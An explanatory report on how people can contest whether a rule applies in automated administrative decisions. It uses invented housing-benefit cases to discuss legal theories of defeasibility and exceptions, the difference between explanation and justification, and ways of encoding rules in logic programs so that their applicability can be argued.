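# Contesting whether a rule applies in a machine-generated justification

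## What it means to contest whether a rule applies

Government offices, insurers, banks and online platforms use software to decide cases under rules, and the software often writes the reasons as well. A machine-generated justification is a text that gives these reasons to show that a decision is acceptable under stated rules or standards. Very often the main reason is that a rule applies. For example, a benefit stops because the tenant was away too long, or an insurance claim fails because the policy excludes that kind of damage. The person who receives the decision can accept the rule and still argue that it does not apply to the case, either because the case does not meet the rule's conditions or because it falls under an exception or exclusion. Researchers in AI and law, who build formal models of legal reasoning, have worked on such arguments since the 1980s. Whether an ordinary person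 can make one against a machine's decision depends on what the designers include in the justification and how the decision-maker handles the reply.

### The absent tenant

In an invented case, a housing office stops a tenant's benefit when the tenant is absent for more than 90 days in a year, "unless the absence was for medical treatment". A second rule excludes tenants whose home was uninhabitable from the absence rule, however long they stay away. Ms A was away for 97 days, 12 of them in a rehabilitation clinic. The office's software stops her benefit and produces a letter with one sentence of reasons: "Your benefit ends because you were absent for 97 days and the absence rule applies."

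Ms A could write back that the decision is wrong because, for example, she will lose her flat without the benefit and the office will then have to house her at greater expense. An official can agree with all of this and still answer that the rule leaves no choice. She could instead write that the rule does not apply to her case, because the clinic stay was medical treatment and without those 12 days she was away for only 85. She is then holding the office to the rule it cited, including the part after "unless", rather than asking for mercy or a better rule. An official who agrees with her can no longer stop the benefit on the ground given.

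This complaint requires two decisions besides the subtraction. The first is whether a stay in a rehabilitation clinic counts as "medical treatment". This is classification, which places a fact under a rule's words. The second is what "the absence" refers to. If it means each day separately, 12 days drop out and 85 remain. If it means the 97 days as a whole, the exception does not help her, because the file shows no treatment for most of them. The software's result implies an answer to both questions, even if the software never checked either, and the letter does not disclose those answers.

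### Validity, conditions, applicability, application and outcome

Legal logic has terms for distinguishing such complaints. One set comes from *Reason-Based Logic*, a formal account of rules and reasons that Jaap Hage began and continued with Bart Verheij. The chapter that sets it out opens with an example about a picnic. Mary and John see rain forecast on national television. They accept the rule that the weather will be as forecast, and the rule's condition holds because rain has been forecast. Mary then points out that the national forecast is poor at predicting the weather in their district. This makes the rule inapplicable, although its condition still holds. The couple have lost a reason to expect rain, but Mary's point does not show that the day will be dry.

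Later John's father, an experienced farmer, expects rain, but the morning sky is cloudless. Both are real reasons, and the couple have to weigh them. On the road, a local radio station whose forecasts they trust announces rain before noon, but they refuse to conclude that it will rain because that would spoil the trip. This time the rule is applicable, and they do not apply it. On this account, applying a rule is an act, and there can be reasons against doing it.

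The distinctions separate five questions when applied to the housing office. In the table, only the complaint about the clinic is based on Ms A's actual facts. The others are hypothetical examples of their kinds.

| | What the office must settle | A complaint of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Is the absence rule in force? | "The council repealed the rule before I left." |
| Conditions | Was she absent for more than 90 days in the year? | "I was away for 79 days; someone swapped the digits." |
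| Applicability | Does the case meet the conditions, with no exception or exclusion taking it out? | "Twelve of the days were medical treatment." |
| Application | Should the office use the rule to draw its conclusion? | "You told me in writing that you would not enforce the rule this year." |
| Outcome | Do other reasons outweigh the one the rule supplies? | "A rule protecting families with small children should prevail." |

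A dispute over a rule's conditions is also a dispute over its applicability, since a rule doesn't apply when its conditions aren't met. Validity is a separate matter. In *Reason-Based Logic*, a rule is valid if a community of reasoners generally accepts it, whereas a legal rule gets its validity from the procedure that enacted it, which is the sense that matters for a housing office. In either sense, only a valid rule can have exclusions. *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, by Bex and Prakken, also separates validity from applicability, following Hage's point that a valid legal rule can be inapplicable to a particular case because of an exception.

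Ms A's complaint is easier to make if she attacks the rule's applicability rather than its validity. If she attacks validity and wins, the rule no longer binds any tenant, but she needs to know its legislative history to make that case. If she attacks applicability, she can concede that the rule is in force and sensible. She needs the rule's text and some facts about her own year, which she already has.

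### Where the rule sits in an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin offers the simplest picture of where a rule fits in an argument. In 1958 he proposed dividing arguments into more parts than premises and conclusion. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on Toulmin's model, present the parts as answers to a persistent challenger. The office claims that the benefit ends. Asked "What have you got to go on?", it gives its data, the 97 days. Asked "How do you get there?", it has to give a general statement that licenses the step from data to claim. Toulmin called this statement the warrant, and in a rule-based decision the rule is the warrant. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the office cites its backing, here the regulation and the date it came into force. The other part relevant here is the rebuttal, the circumstance in which the warrant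 loses its authority.

Toulmin's own example, which Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through in detail, concerns a man named Harry. Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become an American. One might ask why "his parents were not aliens" does not simply join the data. Toulmin's answer was that the two facts do different work. Birth in Bermuda establishes the presumption by itself, while the parents' status only removes one way of upsetting it. For Ms A the difference is practical. The office can start from 97 days without first proving that none of them went on treatment, and the presumption then stands until somebody raises the clinic. If she does not know that the exception exists, nobody will. (Theorists disagree about whether anyone could list all of a rule's exceptions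 in advance.)

Bex and Prakken turn the scheme into a formal rule:

*w*: *G*, Backed(*w*), ∼*R* ⇒ *C*

Here *w* is the name of the warrant, *G* stands for the grounds (Toulmin's data), Backed(*w*) for the warrant's validity, *R* for the rebuttal and *C* for the claim. The sign ∼ marks an assumption that holds until someone establishes the contrary, and the double arrow means "presumably". Applied to the absence rule, the formula means that if the tenant was absent for more than 90 days, the rule is in force, and nobody has shown that the absence was for medical treatment, then presumably the benefit ends. An argument that establishes *R* removes the assumption, so the conclusion no longer follows, though the opposite conclusion does not follow either.

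Bex and Prakken find Toulmin ambiguous about whether a "rebuttal" only disables the warrant or also supports the opposite claim, and they adopt the weaker reading. Later writers use "undercutting" for an attack on the step from a rule's conditions to its conclusion, and "rebutting" for an argument for the opposite conclusion. Ms A's point about the clinic is an undercutting attack, so she has to prove only that this rule does not end her benefit, not that she is entitled to it on every ground.

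The other side can also contest whether a rule applies. In *Argumentation in AI and law*, Sartor imagines a driver, Lisa, whom the police fine for speeding. She answers that she had to speed to prevent a greater harm. The reply is that she was speeding to get to a business meeting on time, and that the necessity rule does not apply to that. Her defence fails and the fine stands. The housing office could likewise answer the tenant's challenge by arguing that the exception for treatment does not cover a stay that was really a holiday with massages, and the tenant may lose.

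Toulmin's model is too limited for this purpose in two respects. He did not discuss attacks on the grounds, and Bex and Prakken's version also treats them as beyond dispute, although a tenant may well need to dispute the count of days. The model also has no separate place for classification. "The stay was medical treatment" is a conclusion drawn from facts such as what the clinic did and who sent her there, and it needs its own warrant. Toulmin's later work with colleagues allows for this by letting the claim of one argument serve as a ground in the next, so a full justification is a chain of arguments. Languages for writing rules in this form also chain arguments, in a more elaborate way.

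### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose that Ms A presses the office for a fuller account. The office replies that the software read 97 from the absence field of her record, compared it with 90, found it larger and returned "stop". This account is entirely true, but it leaves her no better able to contest the decision. If she mentions the clinic, the office can correctly answer that the software did exactly what the account describes.

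Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish explanations from justifications. An explanation describes the process that led to a decision, while a justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. Someone who objects to an explanation can only claim that the process went differently. To object to the decision itself, she needs a standard to judge it by, which an explanation may not contain. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant that his income is below the threshold needed to cover the instalments. If the bank stops there, he may well ask what makes the threshold legitimate, which the bank has not told him. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that designers should let people who want to contest a decision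 see its rationale as well as the system's workings.

Advice on how to get a better result next time has a similar limit. "Seven fewer days away and you would have kept the benefit" is correct, and useful for planning next year. Ms A can even work out from it that 12 days would be enough to matter. But she can't tell from it whether anyone treated the clinic stay as an exception, or considered the question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls the use of such advice recourse, which aims to change a future decision. It contrasts recourse with contestability, which gives a person information she can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. (The paper reserves "justification" for the case for using a model on a whole population, which is not how the word is used here.) *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*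 (2026) ranks the grounds for contesting an algorithmic decision in four levels and finds that standard explanations support only the two weakest.

Scholars disagree about how much explanation and justification differ. The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to a norm outside the system, such as a law. Tajouri and colleagues think it need not, provided the reasons can win the recipient's reasoned agreement. This disagreement has little effect when an office claims to be following a rule, because the rule is the outside norm. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, bring the two notions closer. They set apart causal explanation, which might cite a judge's politics, and argue that a justification and a rational reconstruction of a decision have the same structure of reasons but different purposes. A justification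 defends the decision, while a rational reconstruction accounts for it without endorsing it. They too deny that describing how someone reached a decision can replace justifying it, partly because the process includes false starts that have no bearing on whether the decision is right.

Explanation is still needed, because a justification can conceal the real reason for a decision. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. If the housing office had stopped Ms A's benefit because of a fraud score, and cited the absence rule because it sounded better, she could win the argument about the clinic and still not get her benefit back. A truthful account of the process would reveal that the fraud score was the real reason.

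### Three requirements

A person can contest whether a rule applies only if three things hold:

1. The justification names the rule and the facts placed under it.
2. The person can attack that link.
3. A successful attack changes the result.

Naming the rule means stating its content, including any exception. Sartor observes that everyday arguments often leave out the warrant. For example, a police officer tells a driver that she owes 100 euros because she was doing 80, without stating the provision. The housing letter does slightly better because it mentions "the absence rule", but it leaves out the exception after "unless" and the 12 days. A letter that met the requirement would quote the rule with its exception, give the 97 days, and add a sentence that Ms A could dispute: "We counted your 12 days in a rehabilitation clinic as ordinary absence."

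Practice can fall well short of this. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements of reasons, each from a different online platform. European Union law requires these platforms to tell users why content falls under the rule cited against it. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, so the figures show that the gap exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. Brandes also concludes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

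To attack the link, a person needs material to do it with and someone obliged to answer. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that a person can have a perfect explanation and still be unable to contest, as when a lender cites "insufficient credit history" and the applicant cannot check what the lender looked at. Stewart collected 120 resolved legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain much of the difference. The coding probably adds to it, because Stewart recorded borderline cases as partial access whenever the challengers could state a specific, testable claim, and people who can do that are likely to do better anyway. The figures are therefore weak evidence that access causes success, but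 the lender example does not depend on them.

How strong an attack must be depends on its purpose. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. A discharge letter from the clinic should be enough to trigger a review, but to overturn the decision, Ms A must also win the argument about what "the absence" covers.

The requirement that a successful attack change the result has an exception, as another of Sartor's examples shows. Nobody knows which of two speed meters the police used, and one of them reads low, so it is uncertain whether Lisa was driving at 80 or at 90. She can defeat the claim that she was doing 80 and still owe the fine, because driving at 90 also leads to it. The office must therefore work out the result again without the defeated step, and change the result unless another stated reason supports it.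 If Ms A shows that the absence rule does not apply to her and the office has given no other ground, the benefit resumes. Stewart lists failure to revise the result as a separate way for a challenge to have no effect, and gives the example of a bureau that acknowledges an error but does not update the record.

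## Whether a rule's exceptions can be listed in advance

The housing office's absence rule has one exception, for medical treatment, and one exclusion, for homes that were uninhabitable. Suppose another tenant, Mr B, goes abroad for two weeks, and an epidemic leads the government there to seal off the town where he is staying. He stays healthy, so nobody treats him, and his flat at home is in good order. He returns after 104 days. Neither the exception nor the exclusion covers him, and the designer of the office's software has to decide in advance how to handle such cases. If the designer treats the rule as complete, the benefit ends and Mr B has nothing to argue. If the designer leaves it open, he can argue for an unwritten exception, but somebody needs the power to grant it. Legal philosophers have disagreed since the late 1940s about which approach better describes legal rules.

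### Hart on "unless" and on general words

The Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart began the debate in 1949 with the example of a student of contract law. In the passage that Sartor quotes, Hart points out that a student who has learned the conditions for a valid contract must still learn what can follow the word "unless", that is, what can defeat a contract that meets all of them. Duress, for example, can defeat such a contract. Hart took the term "defeasible" from property law, where a defeasible interest is one that ends if certain events happen. A defeasible rule likewise yields its conclusion unless something defeats it.

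In *The Concept of Law* (1961) Hart added a point about language. General words have what he called open texture: they fit some things clearly, and no drafter can remove the doubt about all the others. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is a vehicle, but is a child's bicycle? The rule's text does not settle this, and whoever applies it has to choose. (How to argue about such words is a subject of its own.)

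These two ideas are easy to confuse. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, separates them with another of Hart's examples. Someone promises to visit a friend, but on the day she has to look after a person who is dangerously ill. She clearly made a promise, so no word's meaning is in doubt, but she need not keep it. In the park, the equivalent is an ambulance that comes for a jogger who has collapsed. Its driver would have a weak argument that an ambulance isn't a vehicle, so she needs an exception. Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti, in *Legal Defeasibility*, the introduction to a collection of essays, report that Brian Bix also treats open texture and defeasibility as different phenomena, although he thinks both leave judges with a similar range of choices. Mr B was plainly absent, so he needs an exception too.

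Hart accepted that it may be impossible to list all of a rule's exceptions, but he denied that this leaves people free to do as they like. He wrote that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," which his critics doubt.

### The murderer who met the conditions

The best-known unlisted exception comes from *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. In 1880 Francis Palmer made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Palmer remarried and gave some sign that he would change the will. Elmer, who was sixteen and knew the will's terms, poisoned him, and the daughters sued. The will was valid, and no statute made an exception for an heir who murdered the person who made the will. The majority conceded that the statutes, read literally, "give this property to the murderer", but still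 refused to let Elmer have it.

The majority gave two grounds. The first was the lawmakers' intention, since they would surely have excluded such an heir if anyone had raised the case. As a comparison, the opinion cites an old Bologna statute that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a vein there. The second was that general maxims of the common law control how every statute operates, including the maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

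The dissenting judge also saw the moral case for disinheriting murderers but thought it gave the court no power to do so. The legislature had specified exactly how a will could be revoked or altered and had forbidden any other way. In his view, the moral case was a reason for the legislature to pass a new law.

The majority and the dissent drew opposite conclusions from the same omission. Both knew that the French civil code expressly bars a killer from inheriting and that New York's statutes contained no such clause. The majority inferred that the lawmakers had thought the common-law maxims sufficient, while the dissent inferred that the court could do nothing without a clause. A designer who finds no exception for quarantine in the absence rule faces the same ambiguity, which the list of exceptions cannot resolve.

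The list of exceptions was still incomplete after *Riggs* was decided in 1889. The New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) describes a man who stood to receive his victim's estate indirectly, through his wife, after she had also died. An appeals court extended the principle of *Riggs* to stop him.

### The case for a closed rule

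A critic of defeasibility can accept the ruling against Elmer and say that the court replaced one complete rule with another, both of them ordinary "if … then" statements. The old rule gave the property to whoever the will named, and the new one adds the condition that this person did not murder the testator.

Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine legal logician, wanted jurists to rewrite the law in this way. A rule "if *A* then *B*" with an exception *E* becomes "if *A* and not *E*, then *B*". The absence rule becomes:

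absent for more than 90 days ∧ ¬ absent for treatment ∧ ¬ home uninhabitable → benefit ends

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If all three inputs are true, the conclusion follows by ordinary deduction and no further information can defeat it, but a tenant can still dispute whether the inputs are true.

Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, adds that whether an exception stands in its own clause or inside the rule is largely an accident of wording. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Luis Duarte d'Almeida's book *Allowing for Exceptions*, he observes that "No sexual relations unless with a person to whom you are married" and "No fornication" forbid the same thing. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) also disagrees with Hart about exceptions that nobody has listed. Some legal systems let officials add exceptions to some rules as cases arise, but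 others have law and rules without allowing this.

The most serious objection is that a rule with unlimited exceptions would give people little guidance. Jorge Rodríguez, whose argument Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti summarise, points out that a person would have to rule out every possible exception before applying such a rule, which nobody can do. Bayón (2002), in *Why Is Legal Reasoning Defeasible?*, argues that if all legal norms were this open, either the law would settle nothing in advance or officials would have to judge each case afresh on all its features. He accepts that some norms are defeasible, but thinks it is probably false that all or nearly all of them are. If the housing office's rule ends the benefit after 90 days "unless there is good reason to continue it", a tenant can learn very little from it about whether she can take a 95-day trip, and an official who is going to weigh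 every reason anyway hardly needs the 90-day limit.

### Why keep exceptions separate from the rule

Sartor replies with a narrower definition: a norm is defeasible if someone can accept the norm and accept that its conditions hold, yet reject its conclusion without changing the norm. The absence rule can meet this definition even if it never gains a third exception. A designer must therefore decide both whether to store exceptions separately from the main rule and whether to admit new ones. Alchourrón's rewriting concerns the first decision, while the objection about guidance concerns only the second.

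Sartor concedes that a set of rules and exceptions can be turned into complete rules with the same outcomes, provided that all the facts are known. An office seldom has all the facts. Before Ms A writes in, her file shows 97 days and perhaps an empty field for treatment. Strictly, the rewritten rule gives no result until somebody establishes that she was not away for treatment. A programmer will probably treat the empty field as "no". The software then relies on a default assumption, as a defeasible rule does, but the assumption is hidden in the code.

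Lawyers deal with missing facts through the burden of proof, which decides who loses if a point remains unproved. D'Almeida thinks this distinguishes an exception from a condition, and Schauer's review describes the argument as convincing. The office must prove the absence, and the tenant must prove the treatment. Bayón answers that this needs no special logic, because a second rule can require the judge to grant the claim if the claimant has proved the conditions and the defendant has not proved an exception. The judge can then reason from that rule by plain deduction. Bayón is right about the logic, but his second rule works only if someone has marked which facts are conditions and which are exceptions, so the software has to keep those marks on either theory.

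There are also practical reasons for keeping exceptions separate. In *The Importance of Nonmonotonicity for Legal Reasoning*, which explains the design of an early system for representing legal rules, Gordon notes that people can learn and remember a general rule without its details. A driver who has just had an accident, for example, has to decide from memory how long to stay at the scene. Separate exceptions also make disputes cheaper, because nobody has to investigate an exception that nobody raises. Gordon admits that people may overlook an exception that matters, and his argument about cost assumes that the exceptions are well documented. Ms A's letter does not meet that assumption, because it leaves out the exception for treatment.

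Sartor's most useful argument for designers is that merging exceptions into a rule discards the reasons for them. His example is European privacy law, which generally requires a person's consent before anyone processes her data but has many exceptions that protect other people's rights and other social values. If these were all merged into one long rule, a reader could no longer see which interest outweighed which. Similarly, if the office has recorded that the exception for treatment exists because patients cannot simply come home, Mr B can argue that he could not come home either. The expression "¬ absent for treatment" omits the reason he needs for that argument.

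Sartor also cites experiments by Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff on how people reason with legal rules. Most participants who read that killers should be punished for manslaughter, and that Bert had killed someone, concluded that Bert should be punished. They withdrew this conclusion when they learned that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions. Lawyers were better than laypeople at withdrawing a conclusion when the law recognised the exception. The experiments support the idea that people naturally treat rules as defeasible, but they do not establish whether the law should admit exceptions that nobody has yet recognised.

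### Holton's "that's it" premise

Holton tries to keep both ordinary deduction and Hart's open-ended "unless". He sees a dilemma in how to complete that clause. A full list of exceptions contradicts the idea that nobody can list them all, while "unless there is reason not to" is empty. His solution is to add a premise, which he calls "That's it", to the effect that no further exception is present. His own legal example is theft, with coercion as the exception. Applied to the tenant, the argument runs:

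1. Ms A was absent for more than 90 days.
2. If a tenant is absent for more than 90 days, and that's it, the benefit ends.
3. That's it.
4. So the benefit ends.

The argument is deductively valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. For Holton, the third line, "That's it", is true when no argument with true premises supersedes this one. One argument supersedes another if it includes all the other's facts, adds at least one, and reaches an incompatible verdict under a legal rule. If Ms A's clinic stay brings her under the exception, such an argument exists and line 3 is false. We can always imagine a further fact that would overturn the conclusion, but this doesn't make line 3 false unless the fact is true.

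This gives a partial answer to Rodríguez. An official who asserts line 3 can be wrong, as she can be about line 1, but Holton holds that an adequate justification does not require certainty. He concedes that his rules are hopeless as a procedure for reaching decisions, and notes the logician John Horty's objection to this kind of proposal, which is that nobody could verify that every possible exception is absent. Software can't do this either. It can check the exceptions it has on file, but beyond those it can only assume line 3. The designer can print that assumption in the letter so that the tenant can dispute it.

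It is less clear what stops officials from denying line 3 whenever they dislike a result. When a judge finds a relevant difference between a new case and the earlier ones, her decision creates a rule that replaces the old one. Further rules about when she may do this would presumably have exceptions too. Holton thinks the restraint comes from judges' shared attitudes about which distinctions are legitimate. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared itself bound by its own past decisions, and in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when this seemed right. Holton compares such declarations to personal resolutions, which make reconsidering a matter harder but not impossible. He leaves open how tightly these attitudes and declarations bind judges. A housing office may have no such tradition, and its software has no attitudes, so the restraint would have to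 come from its procedures.

### When a rule is applicable and nobody applies it

Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020), in *Exceptions in International Law*, call a rule applicable when it is valid, the case lies within its scope (the right territory, period and persons), and the case meets its ordinary conditions. They say an exception exists when an applicable rule is not applied. Their "applicable" therefore covers more cases than the word does elsewhere in this report, where an exception makes a rule inapplicable. As in the picnic story, applicability is only a reason to apply the rule, and something else can cancel or outweigh that reason.

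They test the idea on the articles on state responsibility. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches an international obligation. Under Article 21, lawful self-defence precludes that wrongfulness. Suppose State V proves that State O breached an obligation and caused it damage. If neither state argues anything further, State O must pay compensation. State O then proves self-defence. Article 2 is still valid and its conditions still hold, but the court does not apply it. The court does not need to weigh the two articles, because the drafters of Article 21 already settled which one prevails. In this report's terms, Article 21 makes Article 2 inapplicable, though State O wins whichever terms are used.

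The difference matters more where no provision like Article 21 exists. In an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station, to keep tramps from spending the night there. An old lady waiting to meet a friend dozes off because the train is late. Her defender could say that the rule's purpose has nothing to do with her, so her being asleep is no reason to apply it. Or he could say that there is a reason to apply it, but a weaker one than the reason against. Hage and colleagues accept both readings. *Reason-Based Logic and law* formalizes the second, which needs the extra premise that the reason against applying the rule outweighs the reason for applying it. The old lady may sleep under either reading, but under the second her defender must also establish that premise. The station manager could agree with him about the rule's purpose and still insist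 that treating all sleepers alike matters more.

Although Schauer has doubts about defeasibility, he makes a similar distinction between a rule that does not apply and one that applies but is overridden. A 20 mph speed limit does not apply to a runner. It does apply to a driver rushing a badly wounded person to hospital, but more important considerations override it.

The two grounds in *Riggs* differ on whether the statute reached Elmer. If the lawmakers never meant to include murderers, it did not reach him. If a maxim of the common law controls the statute, it reached him and the court declined to apply it. The dissenting judge thought that the statute reached Elmer and that the court had no authority to decline. This disagreement about who may refuse to apply a rule is hard to state without treating application as an act separate from the rule's reach.

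### What to close, and who may add an exception

With a closed rule, Ms A can work out before she travels whether she will lose her benefit, and two officials with the same file should reach the same result. A closed rule is also easier to test. The absence rule has one threshold, one exception and one exclusion, so a tester who treats each as a yes-or-no question has eight kinds of case to run. Sartor himself thinks complete rules can suit a small set of norms when the aim is to settle every case in advance.

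The burden falls on people like Mr B. The software has no field for his reason, so it correctly reports that none of the listed exceptions applies. His argument that the rule should not apply to people physically prevented from returning gets the same answer as a plea for mercy. If he complains, an official may check the 104 days, find the count correct and close the file.

A designer can't settle the matter by preference alone, because fixing the list of exceptions in software does not fix it in law. If the law lets officials or courts recognise new exceptions, a program with a fixed list will sometimes produce decisions that the law would not support. If the law fixes the list, a program or clerk that grants Mr B an unlisted exception exceeds its powers, which was the dissent's complaint in *Riggs*. On Schauer's view, the answer varies with the legal system and the rule, and even specialists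 may disagree about it. In the collection that Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti introduce, Richard Tur argues that common-law courts treat norms as defeasible almost everywhere, while Jonathan Nash argues that courts in the United States, a common-law country, mostly do not. The office therefore needs legal advice on this rule before anyone writes code for it.

Where the law allows new exceptions, the software can still work from a closed list. It checks the exception for treatment and the exclusion for uninhabitable homes, and the office states in its letter that it found neither and assumes there is no other. If a tenant claims an exception that is not on the list, the software passes the claim to an official with the authority to recognise one. The official records whether she accepts it, on what ground, and under what power. This preserves much of the rule's guidance, because a tenant planning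 a long holiday knows that the 90 days will count unless a named official finds a ground for an exception. The office can make exceptions even harder to grant, for instance by requiring a second signature or a ground connected with the rule's purpose.

If no official has this authority, the letter should say so. Otherwise Mr B would spend his time trying to persuade someone who cannot help him, when he needs to go to a court or to the council that made the rule.

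## Writing rules so that their applicability can be argued

Once the housing office knows which exceptions the law allows and who may add to them, somebody has to write the absence rule in a form that software can run. Ms A can have the software re-evaluate only the parts that its author represented separately. If the rule, its exception and its exclusion are separate items, she can contest one of them and an official can enter the result. If a programmer has combined them into a single test on the number 97, an official who agrees with her has no way to record that in the software.

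### A plain conditional

The simplest form for a rule is "if … then". *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), the best-known early example, translated a large part of a 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under the Act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. To find out whether someone is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions, and from each condition to whatever would establish it, until it reaches something it can compute, look up or put to the user.

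In the sample consultation, the user states that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father, then answers questions about William. At any question, the user can type "why" to see which rule depends on the answer. After the result, the user can type "how" to see the rule and facts behind it, and type it again to see the next level down. The whole record is a proof tree, with the conclusion at the top and the facts at the bottom.

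The absence rule in this style, without its exception, is:

```
the benefit of x ends
    if x was absent for n days in the year
    and n is greater than 90
```

For Ms A it produces this tree:

```
the benefit of Ms A ends
    Ms A was absent for 97 days      (from her record)
    97 is greater than 90            (computed)
```

She can dispute the figure of 97 because the proof tree states it on its own line. If the true figure is 79, the office corrects that fact and the conclusion no longer follows. But a proof tree contains only what the proof used. It doesn't mention the clinic or state that the rule applies to her, so if she thinks the rule doesn't apply, there is no line for her to dispute.

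Sergot and colleagues did provide for exceptions. Section 11 of the Act gives citizenship to one group of people and then takes some of them out again, so the program's rule ends with a condition that the person is *not* among those taken out. Prolog counts such a "not" as true when every attempt to prove the statement fails. This is called negation as failure, and it is safe only if whatever the program does not know is in fact false. The absence rule would gain two lines:

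```
    and not [x was absent for treatment]
    and not [the home of x was uninhabitable]
```

This is an improvement because the tree now includes a line about treatment that Ms A can contradict. But the line is the same whether the office asked her about treatment and she answered "no" or nobody asked. The nationality program at least prompts its user for missing facts, but housing software that reads a file will treat an empty field as "no".

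Every exception must also be written inside the rule, so if the council enacts a further exclusion in a separate regulation, a programmer has to edit the absence rule to add it. A tenant cannot tell the program that the council has repealed the rule, because the program's statements are about people and dates, not rules. Sergot and colleagues would not count these limits as failures, because they aimed to apply legislation mechanically to individual cases and expressly left the simulation of legal reasoning to others.

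### A name for the rule

Statutes often refer to their own provisions. A later subsection of the Nationality Act covers people who are not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". To encode it, Sergot and colleagues had to change the earlier rules to record the section under which a person became a citizen.

Gordon (1993), in *The Pleadings Game*, met the same problem in American commercial law. One section requires a lender to file a statement to make its claim on a borrower's property effective, except where another section, cited by number, lets the lender take possession instead. Gordon gives every rule a name so that other rules can refer to it. The Pleadings Game is a program in which two parties to a lawsuit find out what they disagree about, but its rule language is useful without that procedure.

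Gordon (2007), in *Constructing Arguments with a Computational Model of an Argumentation Scheme*, revised the language. In the later version, the absence rule starts out as:

```
(rule absence
  (if (and (days-absent ?t ?n)
           (more-than ?n 90))
      (benefit-ends ?t)))
```

Each bracket begins with a relation, followed by the things it relates. A word that starts with a question mark stands for any value, so `?t` is any tenant and `?n` is any number. The last line is the conclusion.

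The name `absence` changes no decisions, and Ms A still loses, but it lets other rules and her own letter refer to the rule. The office can also attach information to the name, such as the rule's date of enactment, the authority that issued it and the text of the regulation.

### "Unless" and "assuming"

Gordon's language has two special kinds of condition. Adding one of each gives:

```
(rule absence
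  (if (and (days-absent ?t ?n)
           (more-than ?n 90)
           (unless (absent-for-treatment ?t))
           (assuming (tenant-all-year ?t)))
      (benefit-ends ?t)))
```

The "unless" line is the exception, which the tenant has to raise and support with evidence. The "assuming" line marks a point that the office takes for granted until somebody questions it, here the invented point that the person held the tenancy all year. (What each side must then prove is a large subject in itself.)

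This "unless" differs from the "not" in the nationality program, because Gordon does not assume that whatever is unknown is false. The argument proceeds because nobody has established the exception. A justification based on the rule can therefore include the true statement that nobody has shown any treatment, rather than the claim that there was none.

The treatment line still has a fault. `(absent-for-treatment ?t)` is a single yes-or-no statement about a tenant, and Ms A spent only 12 of her 97 days in the clinic. If the office enters "no", those 12 days count for nothing. If it enters "yes" for anyone who had some treatment, a tenant could spend one night in hospital and 200 at the beach and keep the benefit. Ms A argues that each day of treatment should drop out of the count. For that, the exception has to sit in a rule about days:

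```
(rule counting
  (if (and (absent-on ?t ?day)
           (unless (treated-on ?t ?day)))
      (counts ?t ?day)))
```

The software adds up the days that count, and the absence rule, now without its "unless" line, compares the total with 90. If the clinic's discharge letter defeats the counting rule for 12 days, the total falls from 97 to 85 and the absence rule's condition fails. The office may still believe that "the absence" means the 97 days as a whole, but it then has to defend that reading against her. In the first version, a programmer had settled the question by choosing where to put the "unless" line.

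### Rules about other rules

Because rules have names, Gordon can reserve four words for statements about them: `excluded`, `valid`, `prior` and `applies`. The housing office's exclusion uses the first:

```
(rule uninhabitable
  (if (home-uninhabitable ?t)
      (excluded absence (benefit-ends ?t))))
```

This takes tenants with uninhabitable homes out of the absence rule without changing its text. An author can often write an exception either inside the rule or as a separate excluding rule. Gordon does both for the rule that movable things are goods, except for money. The sensible choice is to follow the legal text, keeping an exception inside the rule if it appears in the same sentence and giving a separate provision its own named rule. A tenant can then find the provision behind each item. The separate form also suits Mr B, whom the quarantine kept abroad. An official with the power to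 recognise his exception for all such tenants can add a rule called `quarantine` without changing anything else.

Validity works similarly, except that the variable now stands for a rule:

```
(rule repeal
  (if (repealed ?r)
      (not (valid ?r))))
```

The 1993 version of the language had a broader word, `backing`, which also covered whether a formal rule correctly represents the law behind it. In that paper's worked example, two lenders dispute who should be paid first from the sale of an oil tanker. One writes a rule meant to express a shipping statute, and the other denies that the rule has backing. When the exchange ends, two of the six issues left for trial concern the backing of rules. Ms A could make the same challenge, because she accepts the regulation but denies that the office's first encoding, with its single yes-or-no statement about treatment, represents it correctly. A system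 that records only whether the regulation is in force cannot record this complaint, so a designer would do well to record separately whether the encoding is correct.

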